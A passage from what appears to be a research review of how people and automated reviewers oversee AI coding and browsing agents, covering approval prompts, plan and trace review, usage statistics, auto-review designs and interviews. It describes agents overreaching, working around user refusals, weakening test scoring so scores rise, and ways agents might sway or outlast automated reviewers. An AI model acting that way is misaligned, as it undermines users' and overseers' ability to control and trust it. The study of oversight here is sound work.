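Wording probably contributed as well. Most people understand what it means for an assistant to read their private messages, but they have to work out what a command will do. Technical details can still help. In the consent-ledger study, unsafe approvals fell from 55.0% to 43.3% when the prompt showed the exact contents of the tool call. Prompts should therefore show the recipient, file and amount, and explain them in plain language.

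The participant's main job may matter most. The volunteers in the consent-ledger study only judged requests, and Yan told participants that their job was to make decisions as the assistant acted, whereas Anthropic's testers had code to write. The simulator experiments on complacency found a similar contrast between people who only watched for failures and people who also had other work.

In *Are You Sure?* (2026), Li, Dai and colleagues gave 303 people ordinary tasks, such as choosing a job candidate, with the help of an agent that an attacker had compromised. Fewer than one in ten of those who saw only a general warning at the start later said they had noticed anything unusual. About a quarter of those who saw an alert that interrupted their work said so, although the alert itself may have prompted some of them to say it. The paper also gives inconsistent group sizes, so the benefit of the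 alert is uncertain. These figures measure how many people reported noticing something unusual, not how many refused an action.

Researchers could measure how much the main job matters by showing the same prompts to two groups and giving only one of them other work. Until someone does this, designers should treat full-time reviewers' catch rates as an optimistic estimate for people who are busy with something else.

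## Experiments in which people review an agent's plan or record of work

A user who can't keep up with requests to approve each action can instead approve a plan before the agent starts, or check the result and the record of its work after it finishes. Either way, the user has to find any mistakes in a long text that the agent wrote.

### What earlier studies of AI advice found

Plans and traces serve partly as explanations, and researchers were studying explanations of AI advice before language-model agents became common. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a 2021 study by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos in which people often followed an AI's wrong suggestions even when they would have chosen better on their own. Explanations didn't prevent this, partly because people took an explanation as a sign that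 the system was competent. Designs that forced people to think before accepting a suggestion reduced overreliance, but people found them frustrating.

Vasconcelos and colleagues found in 2023 that explanations can reduce overreliance on AI. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) cites that work to support the claim that people put less effort into checking when checking is cumbersome. An explanation should therefore help most when it makes a mistake easier to find. The paper also cites a 2024 review of 106 experiments by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, which found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the person or the AI working alone.

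### Editing plans and steering the work

In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) had 248 people use a simulated assistant for six everyday tasks. The assistant wrote a numbered plan and then turned each main step into one action. About half of the participants could edit the plan by adding, deleting, splitting or rewriting steps. About half, including some of the same people, could steer the execution by approving each action, giving feedback or choosing a different action. Some participants could do neither.

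The assistant ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is now very old, so its error rates are a poor guide to current agents. People's reactions to a plausible plan may have changed less.

The table shows how often each group's final result was correct. The researchers rated three of the plans perfect and three flawed.

| Task | Neither | Steering only | Editing only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy euros and sell dollars (flawed plan) | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
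| Pay a credit card bill (flawed plan) | 78% | 72% | 66% | 75% |
| Book a TV repair (flawed plan) | 44% | 42% | 36% | 52% |
| Set and change alarms (perfect plan) | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| Book return flights (perfect plan) | 98% | 91% | 92% | 90% |
| Plan a trip to Japan (perfect plan) | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |
| Average | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |

The averages didn't differ significantly, but the results for some individual tasks did. Editing helped with the currency task. The assistant took one action for each main step, and the plan put both transactions in one main step, so the assistant carried out only the first. Participants could fix this by splitting the step, but few did. A tutorial had taught them this one-action rule, but anyone who forgot it would have seen nothing wrong, because the plan mentioned both transactions.

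However, editing lowered the average quality of all three perfect plans. The damage was clearest in the alarm task, where people who could edit the plan got significantly fewer correct results. People used the editing buttons most often to delete steps (394 times, compared with 183 additions and 126 splits), and one participant called the plans "far, far too detailed". Some people may have deleted lines that looked redundant but contained a detail the assistant needed.

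Steering helped most with the trip to Japan. The plan was fine, but the assistant then usually picked an itinerary that didn't match the request. More than three quarters of the people who could have corrected this still ended up with a wrong result. Approving a good plan therefore doesn't guarantee that the agent will carry it out correctly.

Participants also said whether they trusted each plan to produce a correct outcome. Those who couldn't edit the plans distrusted about 13% of the flawed ones and about 13% of the perfect ones, which suggests they couldn't tell the two apart. This comparison is a little unfair to them, because the flawed plan for the credit card bill led to a correct result 78% of the time without help. The currency plan is a clearer case because it never worked unless someone edited it, and 80% to 89% of the people who couldn't edit it still trusted it.

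Letting people edit or steer did not make their trust more accurate, and it made the work more demanding and lowered their confidence. As agents improve, there will be fewer errors to fix by editing, but people can still spoil a good plan. He and colleagues suggest showing users the action each step would lead to, so they can see the effect of an edit before anything runs.

### Asking people about a plan's assumptions

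Designers can also make people think about a plan before they accept it. Ghosh and colleagues gave 214 people five writing tasks, each with a finished plan and a draft based on it. Three of the plans contained a planted error, such as a missing step. One group had to pick a step and identify what the AI had assumed when writing it. A second group had to pick the most important step and consider what would happen if it changed or failed. A third group did both, and a fourth did neither.

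People who answered the question about assumptions judged the plans and drafts more accurately than those who answered the "what if" question, and accepted fewer of the flawed ones. The paper concludes that the assumptions question reduced overreliance most effectively. But the difference between asking it and asking nothing, which is the main comparison a designer needs, was not statistically significant.

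In a second analysis, which adjusts for differences between participants and tasks, people who saw the assumptions question appeared to have lower odds of an accurate judgment than people who saw no question (odds ratio 0.45). However, the order of the four groups and the effect of the planted errors are both reversed from the raw results. This would happen if the researchers had accidentally set up the analysis to predict wrong judgments, in which case the result would favor the question. Until someone resolves the contradiction, the experiment is weak evidence for or against the question.

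Participants rated the two questions together as more helpful than either one alone, but answering both did not make them more accurate. The researchers also watched 12 other people do some of the tasks, and five focused on the draft before the plan.

### Planning together and taking over

Magentic-UI is a Microsoft Research interface for an agent that uses a web browser. The user can edit the plan before it runs and take over the browser at any time, and the agent needs approval for actions it can't reverse. At the end, the user gets an answer with a summary and can open the trace, which lists every action alongside screenshots.

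Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested Magentic-UI with 12 employees of a large technology company, who ran three tasks at the same time. Excluding attempts that ran out of time or hit technical problems, one of nine attempts to order a pizza went wrong, as did five of ten attempts to collect recipes. In the third task, working out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium, ten of twelve attempts ended with a wrong answer.

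The agent's most common mistake in the aquarium task, made six times, was estimating the youth price when it couldn't find it. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the right answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, which affected the price. Only two participants noticed this, one because the agent asked and the other because they happened to be looking at the right moment. Another participant said "I'm just gonna trust it" after seeing that the agent wasn't using the official website.

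These participants had many ways to intervene, but they first had to notice that something was wrong. The researchers chose tasks that sometimes caused errors, so the failure rates don't represent everyday use. The study had no comparison group without the controls, so it can't show how much any of them helped.

Other user studies have been more favorable to shared control. According to Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, people and agents working together did better than agents alone in tests of Magentic-UI and of Cocoa, which lets a person and an agent plan and carry out work together. But Cocoa's users spent more time inspecting output than on any other kind of interaction.

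Some participants in the Magentic-UI study wanted to answer the agent's approval requests by suggesting an alternative, not just with yes or no. Many liked its clarifying questions, and two wanted to receive them all at once. Several changed their goals after seeing a result, for example by adding dishes to an order after seeing the menu. Some review would therefore remain useful however reliable agents become, because an agent can't follow wishes that its user doesn't have yet.

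### Why a reasonable process can mislead

People complained that the trace was long and repetitive, so Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues designed three ways to summarize it. The *flowchart* showed the main actions in order. The *citation* version was a short written account with links to screenshots. The *specification* listed the requirements for a correct answer and the assumptions the agent had made.

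Twelve people, eight of them from the first study, used these summaries to judge finished tasks. They recognized 9 of 23 wrong answers with the flowchart, 12 of 23 with the citation version and 15 of 23 with the specification. Each design came with different tasks, so the tasks may explain some of the difference. People also spent more time on each wrong answer with the specification, about nine minutes, compared with seven with the flowchart and five with the citation version.

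When participants accepted a wrong answer, they often said that the process looked reasonable. One wrote that "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical". An outline of the aquarium task might list finding the prices, multiplying them by the number of visits and comparing the total with the cost of the passes. This method is right, and the outline looks the same whether the agent found the youth price or made it up. People compare the outline with what they would have done and find that it matches, so they have no reason to check the step that went wrong.

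Seeing supporting evidence reassured people in a similar way. Some accepted a wrong answer without looking at all the screenshots, because the screenshots seemed to cover everything they would have checked.

A list of requirements gives the user something more specific to test. A user who asked for a Friday train, for example, can check whether the agent searched for Friday trains. A list of assumptions shows the user choices they can disagree with, such as the agent's decision to treat the family as nonresidents, which is one line among many in a trace. One participant also liked that the specification showed what the agent had failed to find, because the other two summaries gave an impression of confidence that the results didn't justify.

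A drawback of the specification was that people lost track of how the agent had arrived at its answer. They went back to the original trace eight times with the specification, four times with the flowchart and twice with the citation version.

### Faster checking with the same catch rate

For their third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues connected the specification to the trace. Users could click a requirement or assumption to go to the relevant text and screenshot. A green check mark meant that the agent had met a requirement, a yellow question mark meant that this was unknown, and a red X meant that the result contradicted the requirement. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this interface and four with the original trace. Half of the answers were wrong.

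In the table, Hedges' $g$ is the difference between the two interfaces in standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval.

| Measure | Original trace | Redesigned trace | Hedges' $g$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 73% | 77% | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
| Time to recognize a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12) |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |

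The redesign seems to have saved time and made people more confident when they were wrong, but these estimates are very uncertain. The first two intervals include zero, and the third barely excludes it.

The small gain in accuracy came from the correct answers, of which participants rejected two with the original trace and none with the redesigned one. The published averages imply that they recognized the same number of wrong answers with either interface, 13 of 24.

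The check marks may have contributed to the false confidence. The researchers wrote the annotations by hand based on the agent's own account, so a requirement the agent wrongly reported as met got a green check mark. A product that generated such a list from the trace could have the same problem. A designer could reserve the check mark for requirements confirmed by something other than the agent and mark the rest as unverified.

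The study may also have underestimated the redesign's effect. Participants could use the web freely, and many did the task themselves, which would have reduced the difference between the interfaces. Several said they wouldn't make that much effort in everyday life. Someone who relies only on what the interface shows might benefit more from the list of assumptions, but might also be more easily misled by a wrong check mark.

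### When a diagram helps

The flowchart did worst in the second study, but another experiment found that a diagram clearly helped. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Review to Reuse*, built Trace2Flow, a tool that turns a finished run into a diagram of connected steps. Users can click a step to see its input and output, and can run it again.

Twenty regular users of AI agents reviewed two or three runs each. They judged the run correctly in 15 of 23 sessions with the diagram and in 7 of 23 with only the chat, a progress checklist and the output. Four of the eight additional correct judgments came from a single task.

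| Mistake in the run | Correct judgments without the diagram | With the diagram |
|---|---|---|
| The agent accepted a fictional place in a CV as European | 2 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| The prompt swapped the destinations of two groups of articles | 1 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| The prompt left out a list of nonfiction books | 4 of 6 | 5 of 5 |
| The agent read the old reviews but did not use them to filter out duplicates | 0 of 5 | 2 of 6 |

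The diagram helped most when a mistake changed the structure of the work. For example, the missing list of books appeared as a missing branch, and one participant said there should have been a third branch. The fictional place didn't change the diagram's structure, because a step that checks a location looks the same whether or not the location exists. This may also explain why the flowchart was less useful in the other study, where people often accepted a sensible process with a mistake inside one of its steps. These results give some support to Hossain and colleagues' suggestion of using a diagram for violations that depend on a chain of earlier actions.

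Every run contained a mistake, so the diagram might only have made people more suspicious. But many of those who recognized the two prompt errors said the diagram was the reason, which suggests they learned something from it.

Accuracy also varied with how people used the diagram. They were right in 17 of the 23 sessions in which they compared sources, for instance by checking the output against the prompt, but in only one of the ten sessions in which they looked at nothing but the output. More careful people may compare sources more often, so these figures don't prove that comparing improved accuracy.

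Participants who checked only the output often checked only that something was there. One participant saw three CVs in a folder and three rows in the results, "so I assumed it worked", but one of the agent's three evaluations was wrong.

A diagram can also make it easier to correct an agent. *From Watching to Steering* (2026) describes VibeTrace, which shows a coding agent's run as a branching diagram. The user can fork the run at an earlier point and add feedback, and the original branch stays visible in gray. Some of Magentic-UI's users had asked for a way to return to a bad step, change it and continue from there. VibeTrace's example cases illustrate how this works, but they don't measure how often people find mistakes. In one case, the user read the summary at the end of the run instead of going through the steps. This saves time but depends on the summary being right.

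### Choices the agent did not report

The researchers compiled the list of assumptions in the redesigned trace by hand. In a real product, software would have to find them, including those the agent never mentioned. For example, a coding agent might change a test's scoring from requiring an exact answer to accepting a similar one. The program would still run and the score might go up, but the score would no longer measure the same thing.

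Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, published a benchmark in October that tests whether language models can find such choices. It contains 300 software cases of three kinds:

- In 100 cases, the researchers removed requirements from a program's documentation. The model has to find behavior in the code that the remaining text leaves open.
- In another 100, they made five changes to each program that contradicted its documentation but still passed the existing tests.
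- The last 100 come from real sessions in which a user later objected to something the agent had done. The model sees only what happened before the objection.

Sun and colleagues tested eight models. In the real sessions, the models cited at least one correct piece of evidence for the disputed choice in 34% to 55% of cases. Their scores for explaining the changes in the second set ranged from 0.13 to 0.69 out of 1.

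The models did worse when there was more to read. In the real sessions, the average for three of them fell from 67% in the shortest third of cases to 42% in the longest third. This is a serious limitation because people most need help with long runs.

The paper also presents a method that organizes a session's evidence before the model reads it, grouping each request with the agent's actions and responses and keeping links to the original record. This raised the share of real sessions with correct evidence to between 37% and 61%. The method helped with most models and tasks, but sometimes a model got better at locating the evidence and worse at understanding the change.

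Sun and colleagues added the method to OpenAI's Codex and tried it on five research tasks. In one, the training data included examples derived from the validation data, so an improvement in the score was spurious. Codex disclosed the key problem in all five tasks with the added review, but in none without it. Five cases adapted from known problems can't show how often this would happen in ordinary work.

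The benchmark results suggest that an automatically generated list of assumptions would often be incomplete. Two participants in the third trace study worried that a short list probably left things out, but other users could easily take a short list to mean that there was little to check. The benchmark scores models, so it doesn't measure how well a person would judge a choice once a model had pointed it out.

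## Usage data from deployed coding agents

Most published figures on how people use coding agents in their own work concern Claude Code and come from Anthropic, which sells it. Researchers at Stanford have collected a smaller set of logs independently.

### Refusing a command and refusing a plan

Claude Code users approved 93% of permission prompts according to a post Anthropic published in March 2026, and 97% according to its announcement in August. If both figures count the same thing, the refusal rate fell by more than half in five months. Anthropic doesn't explain the change. Users may have become less careful, or the agent may have proposed fewer actions worth refusing. Standing rules that let routine commands run without asking are a less likely cause. As users add more of these rules, a larger share of the remaining prompts should be doubtful, which would lower the approval rate.

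Users also rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code presented, which Anthropic takes as a sign that they look at plans more carefully than at commands. They probably do, but part of the gap exists because one plan covers many actions. If users independently refused 3% of prompts, a task with 16 prompts would have a 39% chance of at least one refusal. Real refusals probably cluster, so this calculation is only a rough guide.

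The buttons also affect which plans are counted as approved or rejected. According to Anthropic's documentation, a user can approve a plan in two ways, but the only way to refuse is "No, keep planning", after which the user tells the agent what to change. Someone who likes the plan but wants a different file name may therefore reject it. Users can also edit a plan in a text editor before approving it, and these edited plans presumably count as approved.

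A user may reject a plan because they caught an error, because their original request was vague, or because their preferences changed, as when people in the Magentic-UI study added dishes to an order after seeing the menu. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a language model to find and label 16,118 episodes in which developers objected to something a coding agent had done. The agent had violated an explicit constraint in 38% of them, misread what the developer wanted in 27%, and overreached in 10%. In 44% of the misreadings, the developer had left out something important. For example, one agent responded to a request for pagination by building a page that scrolls endlessly. These objections concern all of an agent's work, not just plans, so the proportions for plans could be different.

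Users also have more to say about plans than about individual commands because they make more of the planning decisions. In Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a model attributed each decision in about 400,000 sessions to the user or the agent. Users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of those about how to do it. A person who leaves the choice of commands to the agent will often have no opinion about a particular command.

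For *SWE-chat* (2026), Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who agreed to publish their logs. In the Claude Code sessions, users followed about 46% of their requests with a correction, a rejection or a report that something had failed. The rate was about the same when the agent had written nearly all the code. So people who approve almost every command still check the agent's work, but they do much of that checking after the agent has acted. That is soon enough to fix bad code that nobody has used yet, but too late to prevent a password leak.

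Developers who review code carefully also don't seem to be more careful with approval prompts. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) surveyed developers and found that careful code reviewers were not significantly less likely to approve actions without close review.

### Rules that remove the prompts

By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule allowing some shell commands to run without a prompt, and Anthropic reports that the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Many of these rules cover far more than a routine command. For example, a rule that allows anything starting with `python` lets the agent run any Python program, including one that deletes files or sends them elsewhere. Anthropic reports that 5% allow every shell command and another 43% have a rule like the `python` one. It is unclear whether these are percentages of all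 active users or only of those who wrote rules, so the share of all active users with a very broad rule is either about 48% or about 24%.

OpenAI found the same habit among its own staff. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that a sizable minority of users allowed every command beginning with `python`. One person's settings always allowed a command that starts another copy of Codex in YOLO mode.

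Anthropic also reports that 62% of users had at some point turned prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. That includes anyone who clicked once to stop prompts about a harmless test command, so the share of interactive sessions that began with prompts off, 25%, is more informative. Some of these sessions may have run in an isolated environment, where Anthropic considers this mode acceptable, but the data don't show how many.

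The approval rate leaves out actions that never triggered a prompt. If a quarter of all harmful actions occurred in sessions without prompts, people could catch at most 75% of harmful actions by reviewing prompts, however carefully they read.

### What experienced users do differently

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compared newer and more experienced users of Claude Code. People with fewer than 50 sessions approved all actions automatically in about 20% of sessions, while people with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. (A turn is the work an agent does between receiving a message and stopping.)

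Anthropic interprets this to mean that new users check each action beforehand, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. It concludes that oversight rules shouldn't require people to approve every action. The pattern fits this account, but Anthropic also mentions two other explanations. New users start with manual approval because that was the default, and experienced users may take on harder tasks that need more input. Some of the rise in interruptions is also to be expected from the interface, since users without approval prompts can't stop the agent by refusing one and have to interrupt it instead.

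The most experienced users were also unusual. The comparison included only people who had signed up after September 19, 2025, and the study appeared five months later, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged at least about five a day. These users may have worked differently from the start. Because the figures are averages over groups, they don't show that the same people approved automatically and interrupted often. Some may have watched closely while others didn't watch at all.

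Users sometimes interrupt an agent for reasons other than catching a mistake. When Anthropic had Claude classify 500,000 interruptions, 32% supplied missing technical context or a correction. In 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to continue alone. Fewer interventions can be a good sign. Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled.

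The Stanford logs only partly match Anthropic's. Baumann and colleagues found that users interrupted Claude Code in 3.5% to 5.2% of turns, depending on how much of the code the agent wrote. But the agent stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3% of turns, whereas Anthropic had found that it did so more often than users interrupted it. Baumann and colleagues call the difference surprising. Their sample consists of early adopters working on public projects, so a difference between the two populations may explain it.

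Anthropic also studied about a million tool calls made through its public API, which other companies use to build their own agents. A person appeared to be involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. These are upper limits, because the model that classified the calls sometimes labeled them as having human involvement when there was none. Only 0.8% of the calls appeared to be irreversible. This figure complements Waghmare and Sufi's registry, where 57% of the tools that change anything were irreversible, because it measures what agents did instead of what they could do. But it also counts calls that only read something, which the 57% figure excludes.

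### A model that answers the prompts

Anthropic responded to this clicking with the automated reviewer, which it calls auto mode. *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced it as a preview in March. Auto mode became the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans on August 14, and Anthropic began making it the default in most of its other apps in late October. People who had chosen another default kept it, although some received a one-time offer to switch.

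Reading files and editing them inside the project folder usually need no review, on the reasoning that the user can inspect and reverse such edits with version control. Zhong and colleagues noted, however, that Git doesn't protect files the user has told it to ignore. Narrow standing rules still apply, but the system suspends very broad ones, such as the rule for `python`. Turning on the reviewer can therefore increase oversight for someone who had such a rule, but may reduce it for someone who read every prompt carefully.

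Most other actions go to a model that works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and errs toward blocking. If it would block the action, the second reconsiders with step-by-step reasoning. In tests of the original version, the first stage alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and adding the second reduced this to 0.4%. But the share of overreach that got through rose from 6.6% to 17%, in a sample of only 52 actions. By the formulas given earlier, the second stage made the model better at telling overreach from harmless actions (sensitivity rose from about 2.9 to 3.6) but also much more reluctant to block (the criterion rose from about −0.1 to 0.8).

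The reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools. Anthropic removed the explanations so that the agent couldn't argue the reviewer into a bad decision, and the tool results because they might contain an attacker's instructions. But if the agent cancels job 123 and the user never mentioned that number, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent looked it up or made it up.

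Users can set limits in conversation, for example by saying "don't push", and the reviewer then blocks matching actions. But the reviewer rereads the conversation each time it checks an action, so a limit can disappear when the system condenses a long session. Only a written rule guarantees the block. To authorize a blocked action, the user has to state what makes it dangerous. "You can force-push" isn't enough, because it leaves out which branch the agent may overwrite.

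When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. If the user approves the action, the automated review resumes.

This fallback stops the agent from trying to get past the reviewer indefinitely, but it leaves some of the hardest decisions to the user. In Yan's experiment, people approved 46.1% of the overreaching actions that a reviewer referred to them. Anthropic says repeated blocks usually mean that the reviewer lacks information about the user's systems. If so, most of these prompts will be false alarms, and users may learn to approve them too.

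Auto mode also encourages the agent to keep working without asking clarifying questions. This reduces interruptions, but a question about what the user meant serves a different purpose from a permission prompt, and the reviewer can't answer it. In Vorwerck's *Running auto mode in production* (2026), an Anthropic publication, customers describe leaving agents to work overnight. Vorwerck also reports that Claude Code now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default, but this figure measures convenience rather than safety.

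### Reviewing what leaves the sandbox

OpenAI's Codex has a similar reviewer, Auto-review. Codex runs commands in a restricted environment, or *sandbox*, and actions that stay inside it run without review. If an action requires going outside the sandbox, for example to contact a website, a second agent decides whether to allow it. The table draws on Anthropic's documentation and OpenAI's *Auto-review*.

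| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| What the reviewer checks | Most shell commands, network requests and changes outside the project | Requests to go beyond the sandbox |
| What it sees | The user's messages, project instructions and tool calls | The user's messages, tool calls, tool results and the agent's visible messages |
| After repeated blocks | Asks the user after 3 in a row or 20 in a session | Stops the turn after 3 in a row or 10 in the last 50 reviews |
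| If the user overrules a block | The agent may retry the action | The agent may retry once, and the reviewer checks again |

OpenAI and Anthropic made opposite choices about what evidence their reviewers see. OpenAI's reviewer can check an agent's claim against a tool's output and look up missing facts, but it also reads text that an attacker or the agent may have written. Anthropic found that adding such text made its own reviewer worse at catching overreach, though that result may not hold for a different model with different instructions.

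Trębacz and colleagues illustrate how auto-review reduces interruptions with 10,000 actions from use inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. Manual approval would have prompted the user for each of the other 720. Auto-review approved 713 of them and denied seven. After four of the denials the agent found a safer alternative, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user.

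Auto-review approved about 99% of requests, compared with 97% for Claude Code's users, although the two groups of requests are different. A sandbox reduces the number of approval requests without relying on anyone's attention, but it doesn't stop an agent from damaging files inside the sandbox.

### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also compared the reviewer with manual approval in real use. It used sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, limited to accounts that allowed this use of their data. A model graded each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A score of 7 out of 10 meant serious damage, such as deleting rows from a production database. Harm that scored 7 or higher and that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the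 reviewer. The rate was also lower with the reviewer at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

The experiment with 1,053 testers found a difference in the same direction, but the flagged sessions can't establish that the reviewer caused the difference, because users chose their own mode, possibly according to the risk. One customer in Vorwerck's article goes back to checking each action by hand when working on live systems, where the worst damage is possible. If many people do this, manual sessions will contain more serious harm even if manual approval works as well as the reviewer. The bias could also be in the opposite direction, since people may use the reviewer for long tasks that give the agent more chances to do damage.

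Because only flagged sessions were graded, the share found to involve serious harm also depends on how many harmless sessions were flagged. Suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions, including ten that involved serious harm, and the safety systems flagged all ten in each. If they flagged 159 manual sessions in total and 417 sessions with the reviewer, serious harm would appear in 6.3% and 2.4% of flagged sessions, even though the two modes were equally safe. This could happen if, for instance, a blocked action made a session more likely to be flagged. Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions it flagged in each mode.

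The model's grades add further uncertainty, because the model had to infer from a record of the session how much harm an action did and whether the user had asked for it. Whether the user asked is harder to determine in manual sessions, where the user may have clicked Allow without requesting the action. If the model treated such clicks differently from written requests, that alone could change the gap.

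The August change of default offers a better comparison. The reviewer became the default for individual and team plans on August 14, while enterprise customers still had to turn it on. Anthropic could take a random sample of all sessions, flagged or not, and have people grade them without knowing which mode was used. It could then compare how the rate of serious harm changed in the two groups. The groups differ in other ways, but a drop in only one of them would be much stronger evidence than the flagged sessions.

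## Interviews, surveys and fieldwork with people who supervise agents

Between July 2025 and September 2026, researchers interviewed and surveyed users, mostly software developers, about why they trust an agent and how they check its work. Their answers leave out any mistakes they never noticed.

### Before, during and after a run

Dhanorkar and colleagues held their 17 interviews in July and August 2025. All the participants used coding agents at work at least once a week, and 12 worked for the researchers' own company, Microsoft. The researchers sorted what they described into four kinds of oversight work:

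- *Control in advance* means setting limits and giving standing instructions. One manager kept a list of things the agent must never delete.
- *Planning together* means agreeing on a plan with the agent and splitting the task into small pieces. One developer wrote the central piece of code himself when the agent kept missing the point.
- *Live monitoring* means watching the agent work and stepping in if necessary.
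- *Later review* means checking and correcting the result. Participants talked about this most.

The interviewer asked what people did before, during and after a run, so the categories partly reflect the questions.

Developers supervised agents more closely when the stakes were higher. One read and approved every line of code going into a larger system, because colleagues would rely on him to know how it worked. Another was happy to let the agent "run wild" on a prototype for a demonstration.

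Participants rarely watched an agent live, probably partly because they had split the work into such small tasks. On production software, an agent usually finished within about a minute. When participants did notice trouble during a run, it was often because the run was taking unusually long.

Live intervention was more common in a later study. Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115 others. In the survey, 69.2% said they interrupt, redirect or stop an agent when necessary, and 40.2% said they let it run with little monitoring. Respondents could choose both answers, and someone who lets most runs finish may still stop a few.

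### Shortcuts in reviewing the result

Dhanorkar and colleagues found that developers used four shortcuts when reviewing an agent's work. The researchers regard these shortcuts as necessary because the systems produce more than anyone can read. Interviews can't show how often a shortcut lets a mistake through, but other studies give examples of how each can fail.

Some developers treated the plan as an accurate account of what the agent had done. One looked only at the plan and the result and said, "I don't care what it does in between." That assumption is wrong when the agent departs from the plan, as it often did when people in the plan-editing experiment asked for a trip to Japan.

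Others took passing tests as proof that the code was correct. One argued that nobody would need to read the code if people could guarantee that the tests captured every requirement. But tests can miss a requirement, as a case from a biology laboratory shows. For *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) observed scientists testing how well agents such as Claude Code and Codex do ordinary laboratory analyses. One task was to compare the speed of fruit flies with a light on and off. The agent should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged across the group. Instead, it used one fly's data for all of them. That fly happened to be close to the group average, so the answer passed the automatic check. The scientists found the error only when they went through the agent's steps.

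A third shortcut was to skim the output, the agent's explanations or a summary of the changes. The laboratory's lead researcher did this well when an agent analyzed how flies walk. He looked at a graph to see whether the left and right legs alternated, as they should. But a glance can miss small errors. The programming language Python counts from zero and MATLAB from one, so an agent that moves data between them can shift every label by one video frame, and the graph will still look plausible.

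Developers also trusted agents more in areas they didn't know. One released a feature written in Go, a language he had not known a month earlier. He said he had reviewed every line "and they looked legit." Even if his review was thorough, he had little basis for recognizing a subtle mistake. Another developer gave the same request to two agents and felt more confident when they agreed. Agreement gives some protection against random errors, but both agents may misread an ambiguous request in the same way.

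### Which permission requests get a closer look

Of the people Salerno and colleagues surveyed, 107 answered questions about permission requests. The researchers recruited them through industry contacts and social media, so people with strong opinions about agents may be overrepresented.

| What respondents said | Share |
|---|---|
| Check requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more carefully | 76.6% |
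| Check unexpected requests more carefully | 63.6% |
| Are more careful at work than on personal projects | 30.8% |
| Have become less careful over time | 33.6% |
| Are more likely to grant permission in an isolated environment | 82.2% |
| Are more likely to grant permission when access is clearly limited | 81.3% |
| Are less likely to grant a request that doesn't fit the task | 67.3% |
| Would never grant access to sensitive data | 61.7% |
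| Would never grant administrator (root) access | 56.1% |

Almost half of respondents (47.7%) said they read approval requests carefully, while 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. In the interviews, people blamed the number of requests and the pressure to deliver for their not reading carefully. One said that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the purpose of using an agent. Another said that with three hours to finish a job, they would read nothing and just test the result.

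Surprise is a useful trigger only for someone who knows what to expect, so a developer working in an unfamiliar language may not notice that a command is odd.

A refusal doesn't always resolve the user's concern either. One interviewee denied several requests from Codex while fixing a bug. The agent then stopped asking but kept working, and he felt it had found a way around his refusals. It may have found a method he would have accepted, but he couldn't tell. Salerno and colleagues suggest letting users say whether they are refusing one action or a whole approach. For example, a user could forbid the agent from opening a password file, or from doing anything that would require the password.

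### Relaxing inside a sandbox

The large majority who would grant permission more readily in an isolated environment have good reason to do so, since an unwanted action does less harm if a sandbox confines the damage. The reduced harm lowers Horvitz's threshold for acting. Three interviewees said they paid less attention to requests in a controlled environment.

How far they can safely relax depends on what is inside the sandbox and what can leave it. A sandbox that holds a copy of a customer database and has an internet connection won't prevent a leak. Isolation also doesn't keep the agent to its task. One interviewee gave an agent access to a whole workspace so that it could change one project, and it changed others too. Another agent asked to delete the computer's C drive, even though it was working in a confined environment.

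The survey had no question about whether people knew what their sandbox allowed. A permission prompt could show whether an action would affect anything outside the sandbox, because the user may otherwise treat an upload as casually as an edit to a temporary file.

### Careful with code but not with actions

*From Delegation to Action Approval* surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026 about how carefully they reviewed an agent's code and its actions. Of the 105 who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers. The difference was not statistically significant, but the 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio (0.41 to 1.42) doesn't rule out a substantial difference.

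The researchers point out that a code reviewer examines a finished text and can return to it later, while someone approving a command, often in the middle of other work, has to predict its effects, which may never appear in the code.

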